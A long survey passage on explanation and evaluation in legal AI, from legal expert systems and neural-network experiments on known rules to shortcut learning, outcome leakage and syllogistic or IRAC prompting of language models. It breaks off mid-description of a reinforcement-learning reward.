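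The auditors preferred reasons for the advice to a record of how the system had produced it. The two did not conflict in a rule-based system, because developers could attach a justification to each rule and display it only when the program used that rule. But the experiment measured only how far the auditors accepted the advice, so it tested whether the explanations were plausible, not whether they were faithful to how the system worked.

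### Why legal expert systems went unused

Even good explanations did not ensure that people used a program. When the MYCIN researchers surveyed 200 physicians, high-quality explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. MYCIN had an elaborate explanation facility, but *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010) reports that the program went unused when its developers moved it to the hospital wards. Shortliffe attributed this largely to the doctors' freedom to decide how they worked, which let them ignore a tool that did not directly help them work the way they wanted.

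Leith thinks that no legal expert system succeeded in practice and that they failed for similar reasons. He began a doctorate on the subject in about 1981, soon became a critic, and wrote his article from an openly personal viewpoint. He draws on published accounts, his own memories and interviews with barristers, which do not show how many lawyers tried these programs. He gives several specific reasons for the failure, but does not mention that the programs could not explain their conclusions.

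Leith's first reason is that developers did not investigate what users needed. David Bainbridge designed a program to help magistrates, who deal with less serious criminal cases in England, choose sentences. It would have let a magistrate considering probation read the relevant statutory provisions and summaries of appeal cases on the spot. Bainbridge believed that this would improve decisions and let magistrates concentrate on matters within their discretion. The program provided much of the material needed to justify a sentence, but it never got beyond the demonstration stage. Leith doubts that magistrates wanted a formal system to tell them what to do, or that technical law was the difficult part of their work.

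The Latent Damage System of 1988 was also meant for experts. Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind built it by turning six pages of dense legislation into a program that could give the legal rules behind its conclusions. Leith objects to the usefulness of such explanations, not their faithfulness. According to Leith, research on lawyers' work has consistently found that a list of rules, in the order a program applied them, does not meet lawyers' needs.

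Leith's second reason concerns the nature of law. Rule-based systems suited Hart's picture of law as having a clear core and an uncertain penumbra, which many British law teachers then accepted. Barristers gave Leith and his colleague John Morison a different picture. They valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of legal rules, and worried about whether their clients were telling the truth. One said that in almost every case success depended on the judge. Another did rely on the law books, but this was in disputes over alcohol licences, where brewers paid leading barristers to contest every word of the statute. Leith mocks the idea of two opponents waving computer printouts at a judge, each claiming that their own printout shows they should win.

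This criticism applies better to programs that return one answer than to FINDER or HYPO, which provided arguments for both sides. It is also partly unfair to Sergot and colleagues, who never intended to develop the nationality program into a fully functional system and stressed that they were applying rules to individual cases, not simulating legal reasoning. Lawyers' failure to use the program is therefore weak evidence that they rejected it. Officials from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, saw a demonstration in 1984 and suggested that people who write legislation might also use it.

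Early supporters hoped that computers would give cheap legal advice to people who could not afford a lawyer. Leith reports that this hope quickly faded, partly because sellers feared liability for bad advice. Explanations could reduce this problem when the user is a professional, who can check the program's reasons and take responsibility for acting on them. A tenant or an immigrant is less able to tell whether the rule the program displays in response to "how 2" is the right one.

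Research money kept the field going despite the lack of demand. Britain's Alvey Programme spent £200 million of public funds on computing in the 1980s and favoured logic programming, among other approaches. Leith argues that academics adjusted their projects to suit the funders. That would explain why so many systems were built without customers, but Leith had opposed the approach for decades and was not a neutral judge of its funding.

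Interviews with American lawyers point to a similar lack of demand. In *Barriers to adoption of intelligent support systems by US lawyers*, Geisler and Rubenstein (1993) interviewed seventeen attorneys from several legal specialities in depth. Their study covered human, administrative, professional and technical obstacles, and identified twenty major barriers to adoption. They predicted that lawyers would continue to adopt expert systems and other electronic aids, but only where these seemed to improve productivity in tasks already suited to automation. They thought lawyers were unlikely to accept systems that assisted with professional thinking, such as interpreting and synthesising material, before the end of the decade.

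The findings were preliminary, and seventeen interviews cannot represent a whole profession. The interviews also covered possible future systems, so they reveal more about lawyers' expectations than about their experience. But the forecast seems to have been about right. Leith writes that by 2000 most researchers had abandoned the term "legal expert system" and spoke more modestly of "decision support".

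### The objection to neural networks

In the 1990s some researchers turned to neural networks, which spared them from writing out the rules. Hunter (1996), in *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks*, recommended them to law firms while conceding that they were "the quintessential black box". He illustrates the technology with a single artificial neuron that predicts whether a court will refuse bail. It has two inputs, each set to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Violence in the crime has a weight of 0.75, and previous convictions have a weight of 0.65. The neuron predicts a refusal if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 1:

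- Violence and previous convictions: 0.75 + 0.65 = 1.40, so it predicts a refusal.
- Previous convictions only: 0 + 0.65 = 0.65, so it predicts bail.

Anyone can work out that this neuron predicts a refusal only if both features are present. But a practical network has many neurons and contains no separate rule that a "how" command could display.

Hunter therefore advised firms to use networks where an explanation was irrelevant or could come from another source. A firm might want a quick estimate of how a judge would decide a routine car accident claim, a bail application or the division of property after a divorce. These estimates could help junior lawyers who had not yet developed an experienced lawyer's intuition. The advice makes sense for a firm assessing a client's chances, because the estimate does not bind anyone, but not for a judge deciding on bail, who has to give reasons.

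Networks were also poor at preparing arguments. They returned one result for each set of inputs, whereas an advocate needs analogies and the best cases on both sides. Hunter suggested including the judge's name as an input, because judges differ in their political views, and in death penalty cases the races of the defendant and victim. These inputs might well improve the predictions, but a court could not accept them as reasons, just as it could not accept the police station's name in the Eastgate example.

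Hunter proposed "what-if" tests as a substitute for explanations. The lawyer changes one feature of the case and runs the network again. If the result changes, the case may well depend on that feature, and the lawyer can research the point. In the bail example, removing either feature changes the predicted refusal of bail, so the test correctly shows that both are necessary. But if the threshold were 0.5, either feature would be enough for a refusal, and removing just one would leave the result unchanged. A lawyer who tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

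Hunter thought networks were absent from legal practice because the technology had at first been too difficult to use, and because by 1996 lawyers did not understand it or doubted that the results would justify the effort. He did not blame the lack of explanations. Unlike Leith, he believed that lawyers had used artificial intelligence for many years, but he counted flowcharts and word-processing macros, so the extent of adoption depends partly on the definition.

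### Explanations built separately from the prediction

Other researchers tried to explain how neural networks reached their results. Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, complained that networks "oracularly produce an output" and left users to guess the reason. He reviewed four remedies. One was to extract rules from the trained network, although Trevor Bench-Capon, who had experimented with networks in 1993, warned that nobody could be sure such rules were correct without already knowing the field. Two others were to show users which factors had counted for and against the result, or to show them the cases used in training. The team that built PROLEXS, a Dutch legal expert system that included a network, had found both unsatisfactory. The fourth was to use a second system to explain the network's output afterwards.

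Aikenhead also distinguished explanation from justification. A network's output might show that three factors were present and had led to the same result in earlier cases. This explains the prediction, but it justifies the result only for someone who thinks past outcomes are enough reason to repeat them.

The best-known attempt at the fourth remedy was Split-Up, which Andrew Stranieri, John Zeleznikow and their colleagues developed in Australia. It predicted how the Family Court would divide a couple's property after a divorce. The developers chose this field because judges have extensive discretion in it, which makes it hard to capture in rules alone (*A hybrid rule – neural approach*, 1999). The statute leaves the judge to weigh the circumstances, so two judges can agree on all the facts and still divide the property differently.

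Split-Up combined rules with neural networks and organised both according to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In this model, data support a claim, a "warrant" justifies the step from the data to the claim, and "backing" supports the warrant. The program generated its explanations from this argument structure. *Split up* (1998) lists judges, court registrars, mediators and lawyers as the program's users. They had different needs and used it in different ways, but all relied on its explanations.

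Suppose a network predicts that the wife will receive 60 per cent of the property, based on a long marriage, her care of the children and her lower future income. In Toulmin's terms, the 60 per cent is the claim and the three circumstances are the data. An explanation in this form can set these out and add the legal authority for considering each circumstance. A mediator could use it to discuss the result with the couple, and a lawyer could dispute one of the circumstances or its relevance.

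The explanation accurately lists the circumstances the network received, but it does not show how the network weighed them. If the network had reached 60 per cent almost entirely because of the wife's income, the explanation could be the same. This is a serious gap in a discretionary field, because the parties often agree on which factors are relevant but argue about how much each should count.

Researchers still recommend arguments as explanations for legal AI. Confalonieri (2025) promotes computer models of argument as a response to the black-box problem because they reflect that legal conclusions are defeasible and open to dispute. Arguments explain a conclusion faithfully if the system reached it by comparing them, but Split-Up built its arguments around results that its networks had already produced.

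## Experiments with networks whose correct rule was known

Nobody could check whether Split-Up's networks weighed a couple's circumstances correctly, because judges have no agreed formula for dividing property. *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) avoided this problem by inventing the conditions for a fictional welfare benefit. Bench-Capon had a program generate thousands of claims, some of which met the conditions, and trained networks on them without giving them the conditions. He could then compare what the networks had learned with the true rule.

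The invented rule has sharp boundaries and no vague terms. It resembles an open-textured problem only in that the network is trained on decided cases without being given the rule. Bench-Capon also ran versions with blurred boundaries and got broadly the same results.

### A benefit with six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant has to meet all six conditions:

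1. The claimant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

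The sixth condition would be an odd policy, but it makes a good test because a long distance counts against some claimants and in favour of others. Sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65.

Twelve inputs cover these conditions. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant "noise" inputs, for a total of 64, to see whether they would confuse the networks. He built three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and trained each on 2,400 claims. Half of the claims were eligible. The program made the other 1,200 ineligible by having 200 fail each condition, and it filled in their other values at random.

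On 2,000 new claims, the three networks were right in 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of cases. Bench-Capon thought this might be good enough even for a legal application.

To test the age condition separately, he then created claims that satisfied the other five conditions and varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women. This was a systematic form of the "what-if" test that Hunter later recommended to law firms. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved claimants of every age, including children. The network with three hidden layers took some account of age and sex, but it accepted claimants who were far too young and set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. All three networks simply treated the distance condition as satisfied.

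### How a network can ignore two conditions and score 99 per cent

The networks could ignore age and distance because most ineligible claims failed several conditions at once. A claim that the program generated to fail on age also had random values for everything else. The claimant might not be the patient's spouse, for example, and the network could reject the claim for that reason.

Bench-Capon's calculation assumes that a condition with random values fails half the time. Suppose a network has learned k of the six conditions and takes the others for granted. It refuses every claim designed to fail one of those k conditions. The remaining 200(6 − k) ineligible claims get through only if they happen to satisfy all k conditions, which has a probability of 1/2^k. The expected number of wrongly approved claims is therefore:

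missed claims = 200(6 − k) / 2^k

The network also approves all 1,200 eligible claims, since they satisfy every condition it has learned. Its accuracy on 2,400 claims is then:

| Conditions learned (k) | Missed claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% |
| 5 | about 6 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% |

A network that has learned four conditions misses 400/16 = 25 claims, so its accuracy is close to what Bench-Capon measured. Learning the last two conditions would raise accuracy by only one percentage point.

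The assumption of one half is rough, because only 6 of the 32 possible five-year records contain at least four contributions, and a random record therefore fails that condition about four times in five. A network that has learned the contributions condition would reject more ineligible claims than the formula predicts, and would lose even less accuracy by ignoring age and distance.

To check the explanation, Bench-Capon tested the networks on ineligible claims that failed only one condition each. Accuracy fell to 72.25, 76.67 and 74.33 per cent. If half of the claims in this test were eligible, a network that had learned four of the six conditions perfectly would score 83.3 per cent, because it would approve all the eligible claims and refuse two-thirds of the others. The networks scored lower, so they had probably not learned even four conditions perfectly.

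### Retraining on near misses

Bench-Capon next retrained the networks on 1,200 eligible claims and 1,200 that failed exactly one condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80 per cent. The other two reached about 98 per cent on the single-failure claims and no longer ignored age and distance. They now accepted women from the age of 45 and men from 50. The five-year gap was correct, but the ages should have been 60 and 65. They applied the distance condition almost exactly for in-patients, but already accepted the relatives of out-patients at 40 miles.

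The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25 per cent on the original test both before and after retraining. No one could have told from this score alone whether the network took age into account.

Retraining worked because Bench-Capon knew the conditions and could produce claims that failed only one of them. Needing this knowledge removes much of the appeal of neural networks, which are supposed to learn from past cases without anyone analysing the law. He considered whether real claims might be mostly near misses anyway, since people seldom apply for a benefit they have no chance of getting, but this would require claimants to understand the conditions.

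The network's weights did not reveal the true rule either, as they did not show that sex mattered more than some of the noise inputs. Bench-Capon also trained a network in reverse, with the outcome as the input, to see which features went with eligibility. Being a spouse and not being absent stood out, but two noise inputs ranked above sex, and distance and patient type seemed to matter little. Eligible claimants can live at any distance from the hospital, so distance and patient type are informative only in combination.

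### The experiment repeated with more data

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 training claims. They added two tests in which only the age condition or only the distance condition was in doubt. The table gives the range of average accuracies across the three networks:

| Training claims | Original test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
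|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.9–99.0% | 71.0–72.6% | 50.5–53.2% | 50.0–50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 94.0–96.1% | 86.3–90.5% | 83.8–86.4% | 74.6–85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0–83.5% | 60.2–65.0% | 64.2–66.5% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.0–99.6% | 97.5–98.5% | 96.7–98.5% | 95.7–97.2% |

Half of the claims in the distance test are eligible, so a network that approves every claim scores 50 per cent. The networks trained on 2,400 ordinary claims did no better.

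The choice of training claims mattered more than their number. Networks trained on 2,400 single-failure claims did better on the age test than networks trained on 50,000 ordinary ones. Compared with networks trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, they learned the rule better but did worse on the original test. A developer choosing between the two by accuracy on that test would therefore have picked the networks that had learned the rule less well.

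These networks could learn the age and distance conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to these two conditions and removed the noise, the networks scored about 98 per cent or more on every test.

The experiments also used a real rule from Dutch tort law, under which a person who causes damage has to repair it only if five conditions hold. One is imputability: the act must result from the person's fault or from a cause for which the law or common opinion makes them answerable. Ten yes-or-no features describe each case, so there are 1,024 possible combinations. After training on 500 cases that covered about a third of these, the networks scored 98 to 99 per cent on ordinary test cases. On 128 cases in which only imputability was in doubt, they scored 91 to 94 per cent, not far above the 87.5 per cent that a network would score by always assuming imputability. By these figures,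 the networks wrongly imposed a duty to pay in roughly 7 to 11 of the 16 cases without imputability.

The cause is the same as in the benefit experiment. Of the 912 combinations in which nobody has to pay, only those 16 fail on imputability alone. A network that ignored imputability would still score about 99 per cent on the ordinary test.

### Explanation tools and readable rules

SHAP and LIME are two widely used tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues applied both to the benefit networks. For a network trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, SHAP rated distance about as low as the noise and left sex and patient type out of the top twenty inputs, which correctly suggested that something was wrong. For one trained on 50,000 ordinary claims, SHAP rated distance and patient type highly, and the network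 appeared sound. Yet the same kind of network scored only about 64 per cent on the distance test, because it did not use distance in the way the rule requires. SHAP's ratings did not reveal this, and Split-Up's explanations had a similar gap.

Programs that produce readable rules can also miss a condition, but someone who knows the law can at least notice what is missing. Steging, Renooij and colleagues, in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, describe several such programs that other researchers tried on the same benefit. One, HeRo, found a highly accurate set of rules that left out contributions entirely. Another let an expert explain why particular claims it had misjudged should fail. After six such explanations, its only remaining flaw was a slightly inaccurate distance threshold.

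Training on near misses has also worked on a more complicated legal model. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, used legal experts' model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. The model derives a verdict from 32 yes-or-no factors grouped under five issues. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, a network trained on 5,000 artificial cases scored 99.5 overall, but only 93 and 95 on the two most complex issues. Training on cases that failed a single issue raised these two scores to 98 and 99. The gain was largest when there were few training cases, which is the usual situation in law.

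### When lawyers dispute the rule

These experiments show that a highly accurate system may be applying the wrong rule, but they cannot show how often this happens in practice. The result depends on how many ineligible cases fail on several grounds at once, which the experimenters chose when they generated the data.

The method also needs a correct answer for every test case. In the tort law experiment, a formula supplied the answers, and each case included fault as a settled yes or no. In court, the parties often disagree about whether anyone was at fault. If a network trained on real decisions allowed roller skates in Hart's park but not bicycles, an experimenter could not mark it wrong without taking a side in the dispute over what counts as a vehicle.

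Researchers who work with real cases therefore often rely on expert opinion. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which deals with the European Court of Human Rights, calls expert evaluation the gold standard for assessing extracted rationales. An expert can judge whether a passage supports the outcome, which tests whether the explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful.

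### Outcomes that leak into the facts

Researchers who don't know the true rule can still look for information a system should not use. Most legal judgment prediction programs learn from published judgments, because the documents the parties filed beforehand are rarely available. But judges write their account of the facts to justify a decision, so it may reveal the outcome.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria et al., 2026) measured this effect with 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. For each claim, the prediction programs received a short description and a summary of the facts. A language model had produced both from the judgment, with instructions meant to keep the outcome out of the summary. The programs had to predict whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, such as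 an order to submit more evidence.

Some of the text still revealed the outcome. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law read the 1,128 claims in the test set, and at least one of them found revealing language in 289, about a quarter. A summary might state outright that the tribunal struck out a claim. Other clues were less direct. The phrase "claimant failed to", for instance, often describes the tribunal's conclusion, which nobody could have known when the claim began.

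For a closer look, the researchers used a simple model that gives a weight to each of 5,000 three-word phrases. These weights are easy to read, unlike those of a large neural network. The language model DeepSeek classified 200 of the phrases as leaks, and the researchers tested how the simple model performed without them. They measured performance by Macro-F1, the average of separate scores for the three outcomes. Each score reflects both how many of the model's predictions of that outcome were right and how many actual instances it found.

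| Test | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| 200 leaks removed from the test set only | 60.85 |
| Model retrained without the 200 leaks | 61.62 |
| Model trained on the 200 leaks alone | 56.07 |
| PhD students with the same information | about 51 |

A model given only 4 per cent of the phrases, all of them supposed leaks, outperformed the PhD students. This result is little evidence of legal skill. But removing the leaks and retraining lowered the full model's score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments are still useful for prediction, provided that researchers check them for leaks.

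The drop may also have been small because the tribunal model replaced the 200 phrases with other leaks that nobody had flagged. In the benefit experiment, a network could similarly ignore the claimant's age because other features usually led to the same result. The list of leaks was also unreliable. When a law professor and a PhD candidate independently classified 30 of the phrases, they agreed on 73 per cent, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53 per cent. One phrase listed as a leak, "unauthorised deduction from", may just name a type of claim about unpaid wages. A claimant would know that before the hearing, so the model could legitimately use it.

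A better solution is to use documents that existed before the judgment. In an earlier study that did this for the European Court of Human Rights, performance dropped. As Watson and colleagues point out, such documents may lack facts that the court later relied on, so leaks may not account for the whole drop. Even this approach may not be enough for language models, including those in accuracy tests of legal prompts. Their training data may include the published judgments, so a model could get a verdict right from memory.

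## Accuracy tests of syllogistic prompts

Researchers usually test a prompt by counting how often the model reaches the same outcome as the court. Published judgments may reveal the outcome or be part of the model's training data, but this matters less when comparing two prompts, because both have the same advantage. Jiang and Yang compared prompts this way in 2023, when they introduced syllogistic prompting. Later researchers have tried similar formats on exam questions, larger collections of cases and newer models.

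### The prompt and its output

Jiang and Yang's prompt has three parts:

1. A sentence explains that in a legal syllogism the article of law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion.
2. The facts of the case follow.
3. A final line instructs the model to use the legal syllogism to "think and output the judgment".

The prompt contains no statute, no list of possible charges and no solved example, so the model has to produce the rule from what it learned in training. It normally writes three labelled paragraphs, for the major premise, the minor premise and the conclusion. A simple program then extracts the charge from the last paragraph. Only this charge counts towards accuracy, so a model can misstate both premises and still get full marks.

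Jiang and Yang compared the syllogistic prompt with two others. The plain prompt contained only a request for a judgment, and the second added "Let us think step by step". For the case of the 840-yuan phone, the model answered "theft and assault" when given the plain prompt. With the step-by-step prompt, it listed the kick and the taking of the phone as separate facts and reached the same wrong answer. With the syllogistic prompt, it stated the rule on robbery, applied it to both acts and concluded that A had committed robbery.

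### A test on 800 cases

The cases came from CAIL2018, a large collection of Chinese criminal judgments covering more than a hundred charges. Jiang and Yang first tested the plain prompt on about 35,000 cases, using text-davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The model was right only about 30 per cent of the time, mostly because it used inexact names for the charges. For example, Chinese law treats drunk driving as a form of "dangerous driving", but the model answered "drunk driving".

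They then chose eight charges that were common and on which the plain prompt had done well, and drew 100 cases at random for each. The results therefore show little about the other charges, where the syllogism might have helped more or less. The table gives the number of correct answers per 100 cases with text-davinci-003:

| Charge | Plain prompt | Step by step | Syllogism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 67 | 63 | 70 |
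| Theft | 92 | 82 | 94 |
| Robbery | 41 | 34 | 45 |
| Murder | 58 | 56 | 64 |
| Rape | 92 | 79 | 95 |
| Property damage | 61 | 64 | 75 |
| Intentional injury | 94 | 89 | 91 |
| Negligently causing serious injury | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| Reported overall accuracy | 64.5% | 58.75% | 68.5% |

Jiang and Yang write that the syllogistic prompt was more accurate for every charge, but their figures show the plain prompt doing slightly better on intentional injury. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the rows add up to 512, 479 and 549 correct answers, while the overall percentages correspond to 516, 470 and 548.

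By the overall percentages, the syllogism got 32 more cases right than the plain prompt. A gap of this size could be luck. The standard error measures how much such a gap would typically vary from one random sample of cases to another. If each prompt had received its own sample of 800 cases, it would be:

√(0.645 × 0.355 / 800 + 0.685 × 0.315 / 800) ≈ 0.024

The gain of 0.04 is about 1.7 times this figure, and researchers usually want a ratio of about two. If the two prompts were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven.

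Jiang and Yang tested all the prompts on the same 800 cases, so a better test would count only the cases in which one prompt was right and the other wrong. Suppose the syllogistic prompt was right in 52 cases where the plain prompt was wrong, and wrong in 20 where the plain prompt was right. The net gain would be 32 cases, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If the counts were 216 and 184, the net gain would be the same but the evidence would be weak. Jiang and Yang do not report the actual counts.

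The syllogistic prompt's lead over the step-by-step prompt is more reliable, at 78 cases, or about four standard errors. But the step-by-step prompt was a weak baseline, since it did worse than the plain prompt.

With an older model, text-davinci-002, the step-by-step prompt scored highest at 49.3 per cent, compared with 40.4 for the syllogistic prompt and 13.1 for the plain prompt. Jiang and Yang call this model's outputs unstable and do not regard the figures as its real accuracy. With the syllogistic prompt, it sometimes wrote hundreds of irrelevant words about evidence, appeals and court staff, and could reach the length limit before naming a charge. The scores therefore partly measure whether the model finished its answer. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

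### What the errors suggest

The step-by-step prompt often produced too many charges. In one theft case, the model listed the theft, the defendant's surrender to the police and the victim's forgiveness, then convicted the defendant of "theft and surrender". In a fraud case, it treated three stages of one deception as fraud, bribery and misappropriation of public funds. With the syllogistic prompt, the model stated one rule and then mentioned only the facts relevant to it, which led to a single charge. Some of the gain over the step-by-step prompt may come from this narrower answer, which helps prediction even if the model does not derive the charge from the rule.

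In a robbery case, the model gave the correct verdict but cited the wrong article for the rule on robbery. It cited Article 266, which deals with fraud, instead of Article 263. The verdict evidently did not depend on the citation, because a model that looked up the rule by its number would have convicted the defendant of fraud. The verdict may still have depended on the rest of the premise, which described robbery.

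In a case of negligent injury, the model's major premise was that negligently causing serious injury constitutes intentional injury, and it then reached the wrong verdict. This would be expected if the verdict depended on the stated rule. However, the plain prompt, which produced no rule, also failed in 93 of the 100 cases of this kind, so the model may already have been likely to choose the wrong charge and generated a rule to match.

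Jiang and Yang suggest correcting the citations with an outside source of law. They also concede that establishing the premises matters more than the deduction, and their experiment did not test whether a model can establish them.

### IRAC prompts on Japanese bar questions

Law schools in common-law countries teach a similar order of analysis called IRAC (Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion). Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2022), in *Legal Prompting*, tried legal reasoning prompts before Jiang and Yang did. They used questions from COLIEE, an annual competition that draws on the Japanese bar exam.

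Each question gives the model one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code and a statement. The model has to decide whether the statement is correct, so guessing would be right about half the time. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about an adult under guardianship. Article 9 makes such a person's contracts voidable, except for purchases of daily necessities and other everyday acts. The statement is that the guardian may cancel a purchase of daily necessities, so the correct answer is no. The model does not have to find the rule, because the question includes the relevant article.

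*Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence and law* (2023), a survey of the field, describes how Yu and colleagues ran their tests. They added "Let's think step by step" to the question, then gave the model its own response followed by a line to complete with "True" or "False". They also trained the model on past questions, either with the answers alone or with explanations as well. The best results came from legal reasoning prompts without solved examples. The work raised the best accuracy on the 2021 questions from 70.4 to 80.3 per cent, or from 57 to 65 correct answers out of 81.

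Japanese lawyers also learn the legal syllogism, and Onaga and Kano (2025), in *法的三段論法に基づく段階的プロンプトによる司法試験自動解答* ("Answering bar exam questions with step-by-step prompts based on the legal syllogism"), built a prompt around it. The model sets out the facts and the article of law, applies the article to the facts and draws a conclusion. Accuracy rose by at least 1.8 percentage points with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the best method from the 2024 competition. One year's test is short, so a gain of 1.8 points represents very few questions. On the 109 questions from the 2023 exam, for example, it would take only two more correct answers.

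Nguyen and colleagues compared IRAC with a plain prompt on four newer models, using 264 questions from three years. The table gives the average accuracy over the three years:

| Model | Plain prompt | IRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.2% | 88.7% |

The IRAC prompt made almost no difference to accuracy. The largest gap between the two prompts was 1.2 points, or about three questions, while the best and worst models were more than 15 points apart with either prompt. This may be because developers now train models to reason in steps, so an instruction to do so adds little.

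Nguyen and colleagues also had several copies of a model debate each question. The copies still got about 17 to 24 per cent of the questions wrong, mostly because the answers required legal knowledge that the supplied articles did not state. A prompt that only sets the order of the argument does not supply that knowledge.

### Adding the text of the law

Deng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Syllogistic Reasoning for Legal Judgment Analysis*, addressed this problem by retrieving the law from a database. They divided the prediction of a criminal judgment into four tasks. In one of their examples, a defendant overdraws a credit card by 18,060 yuan and does not repay the bank:

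1. For the major premise, the model describes the kind of article it needs, and a search program uses this description to find real articles. The model then checks whether they cover the facts and can repeat the search. Here it finds Article 196, on credit card fraud.
2. For the minor premise, the model lists four elements of the crime. These are a person who can bear criminal responsibility, a state of mind (intent), a protected interest (the bank's property) and the outward events (time, place, act and result).
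3. The model explains which article applies and why.
4. It predicts the charge and the sentence.

Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT carry out these tasks for 23,913 Chinese cases. Twenty-two people with legal training then corrected 11,239 of the results, which cover 80 charges and 124 articles. If a corrected version did not contain the court's actual charge, another person had to correct it. This procedure produces syllogisms that lead to the court's charge, but it cannot show how the court or ChatGPT reached a decision.

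On the full set of cases, all four models that Deng and colleagues tested predicted charges and sentences better with the syllogism than with a plain prompt. The table shows how often ChatGPT's first answer was right, including with versions of the syllogism that leave out one part. The sentence score gives less credit for vague answers. For example, a correct range that spans twelve years gets half credit.

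| Version | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 44.3 | 28.0 |
| Full syllogism | 55.0 | 53.2 |
| Original facts in place of the four elements | 52.3 | 46.2 |
| Four elements without retrieved law | 39.9 | 25.1 |

The full syllogistic prompt was much more accurate than the plain prompt at predicting charges, but most of the gain seems to come from the retrieved articles of law it includes. Without them, the remaining steps did worse than the plain prompt. This comparison is imperfect because the version without the articles also replaced the original facts with the model's summary of them.

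Some of the gains in sentencing have a simpler cause. With the plain prompt, two of the other models often returned a statement that there was not enough information to determine a sentence. The syllogism gave them enough material to produce an answer, and a rough answer scores higher than no answer.

With the syllogistic prompt, ChatGPT's first choice of article was right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the charge. Some of this gap may be because a judgment can cite several articles. But the gap also suggests that ChatGPT often reached the right charge without identifying the right article, as in Jiang and Yang's robbery case.

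A fairer test of the format gives the same law to every system. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with real criminal cases from 18 countries. Each system received evidence, candidate statutes and comparable precedents, but not the charge. A syllogistic prompt raised the charge accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, from 47.7 to 56.3 per cent (from 61 to 72 correct answers out of 128). The gain is about 1.4 standard errors if the samples were independent, so, as in Jiang and Yang's experiment, it is encouraging but could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 reached 89.1 per cent without the syllogistic prompt.

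The format also seems to have changed the kind of mistakes the model made. For every case, lawyers had written out the court's judgment and two bad alternatives. One applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the other relied on unsupported legal grounds. Tu and colleagues classified each prediction by which of the three judgments it most resembled:

| Closest judgment | Plain model | Syllogistic prompt |
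|---|---|---|
| The court's judgment | 70 cases | 87 cases |
| Rigid application of the statute | 19 cases | 23 cases |
| Unsupported grounds | 39 cases | 18 cases |

With the syllogistic prompt, about half as many outcomes resembled unsupported judgments, but slightly more resembled rigid ones. This is plausible for a format that starts with a rule and has no separate step for mitigating circumstances. However, the classification compares only the type and length of the punishment, so it does not show that the model's reasoning was rigid or unsupported.

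### Rewarding the form of a syllogism

*Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that small open models need to learn the structure in training, not only from a prompt, because even a perfect search for the law does not show them how to apply abstract rules to new facts. Two other projects have used reinforcement learning to train models to produce legal syllogisms or similar arguments. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a formula gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

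The first project is SyLeR, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present in *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models*. It answers legal questions instead of predicting judgments. For each question, a search program retrieves one statute and three court cases linked to it. GPT-4o wrote ten example syllogisms for each training question to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Because GPT-4o worked backwards from the correct answer, the examples show how to justify a known answer rather than find one.

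An answer that is not a syllogism receives no reward. Otherwise, the reward is the sum of three terms:

- **Major premise:** the average of its similarity to the statute and its mean similarity to the three cases.
- **Minor premise:** its similarity to the user's question.
- **Conclusion:** its overlap in wording with a reference answer, measured by a standard set of scores called ROUGE.

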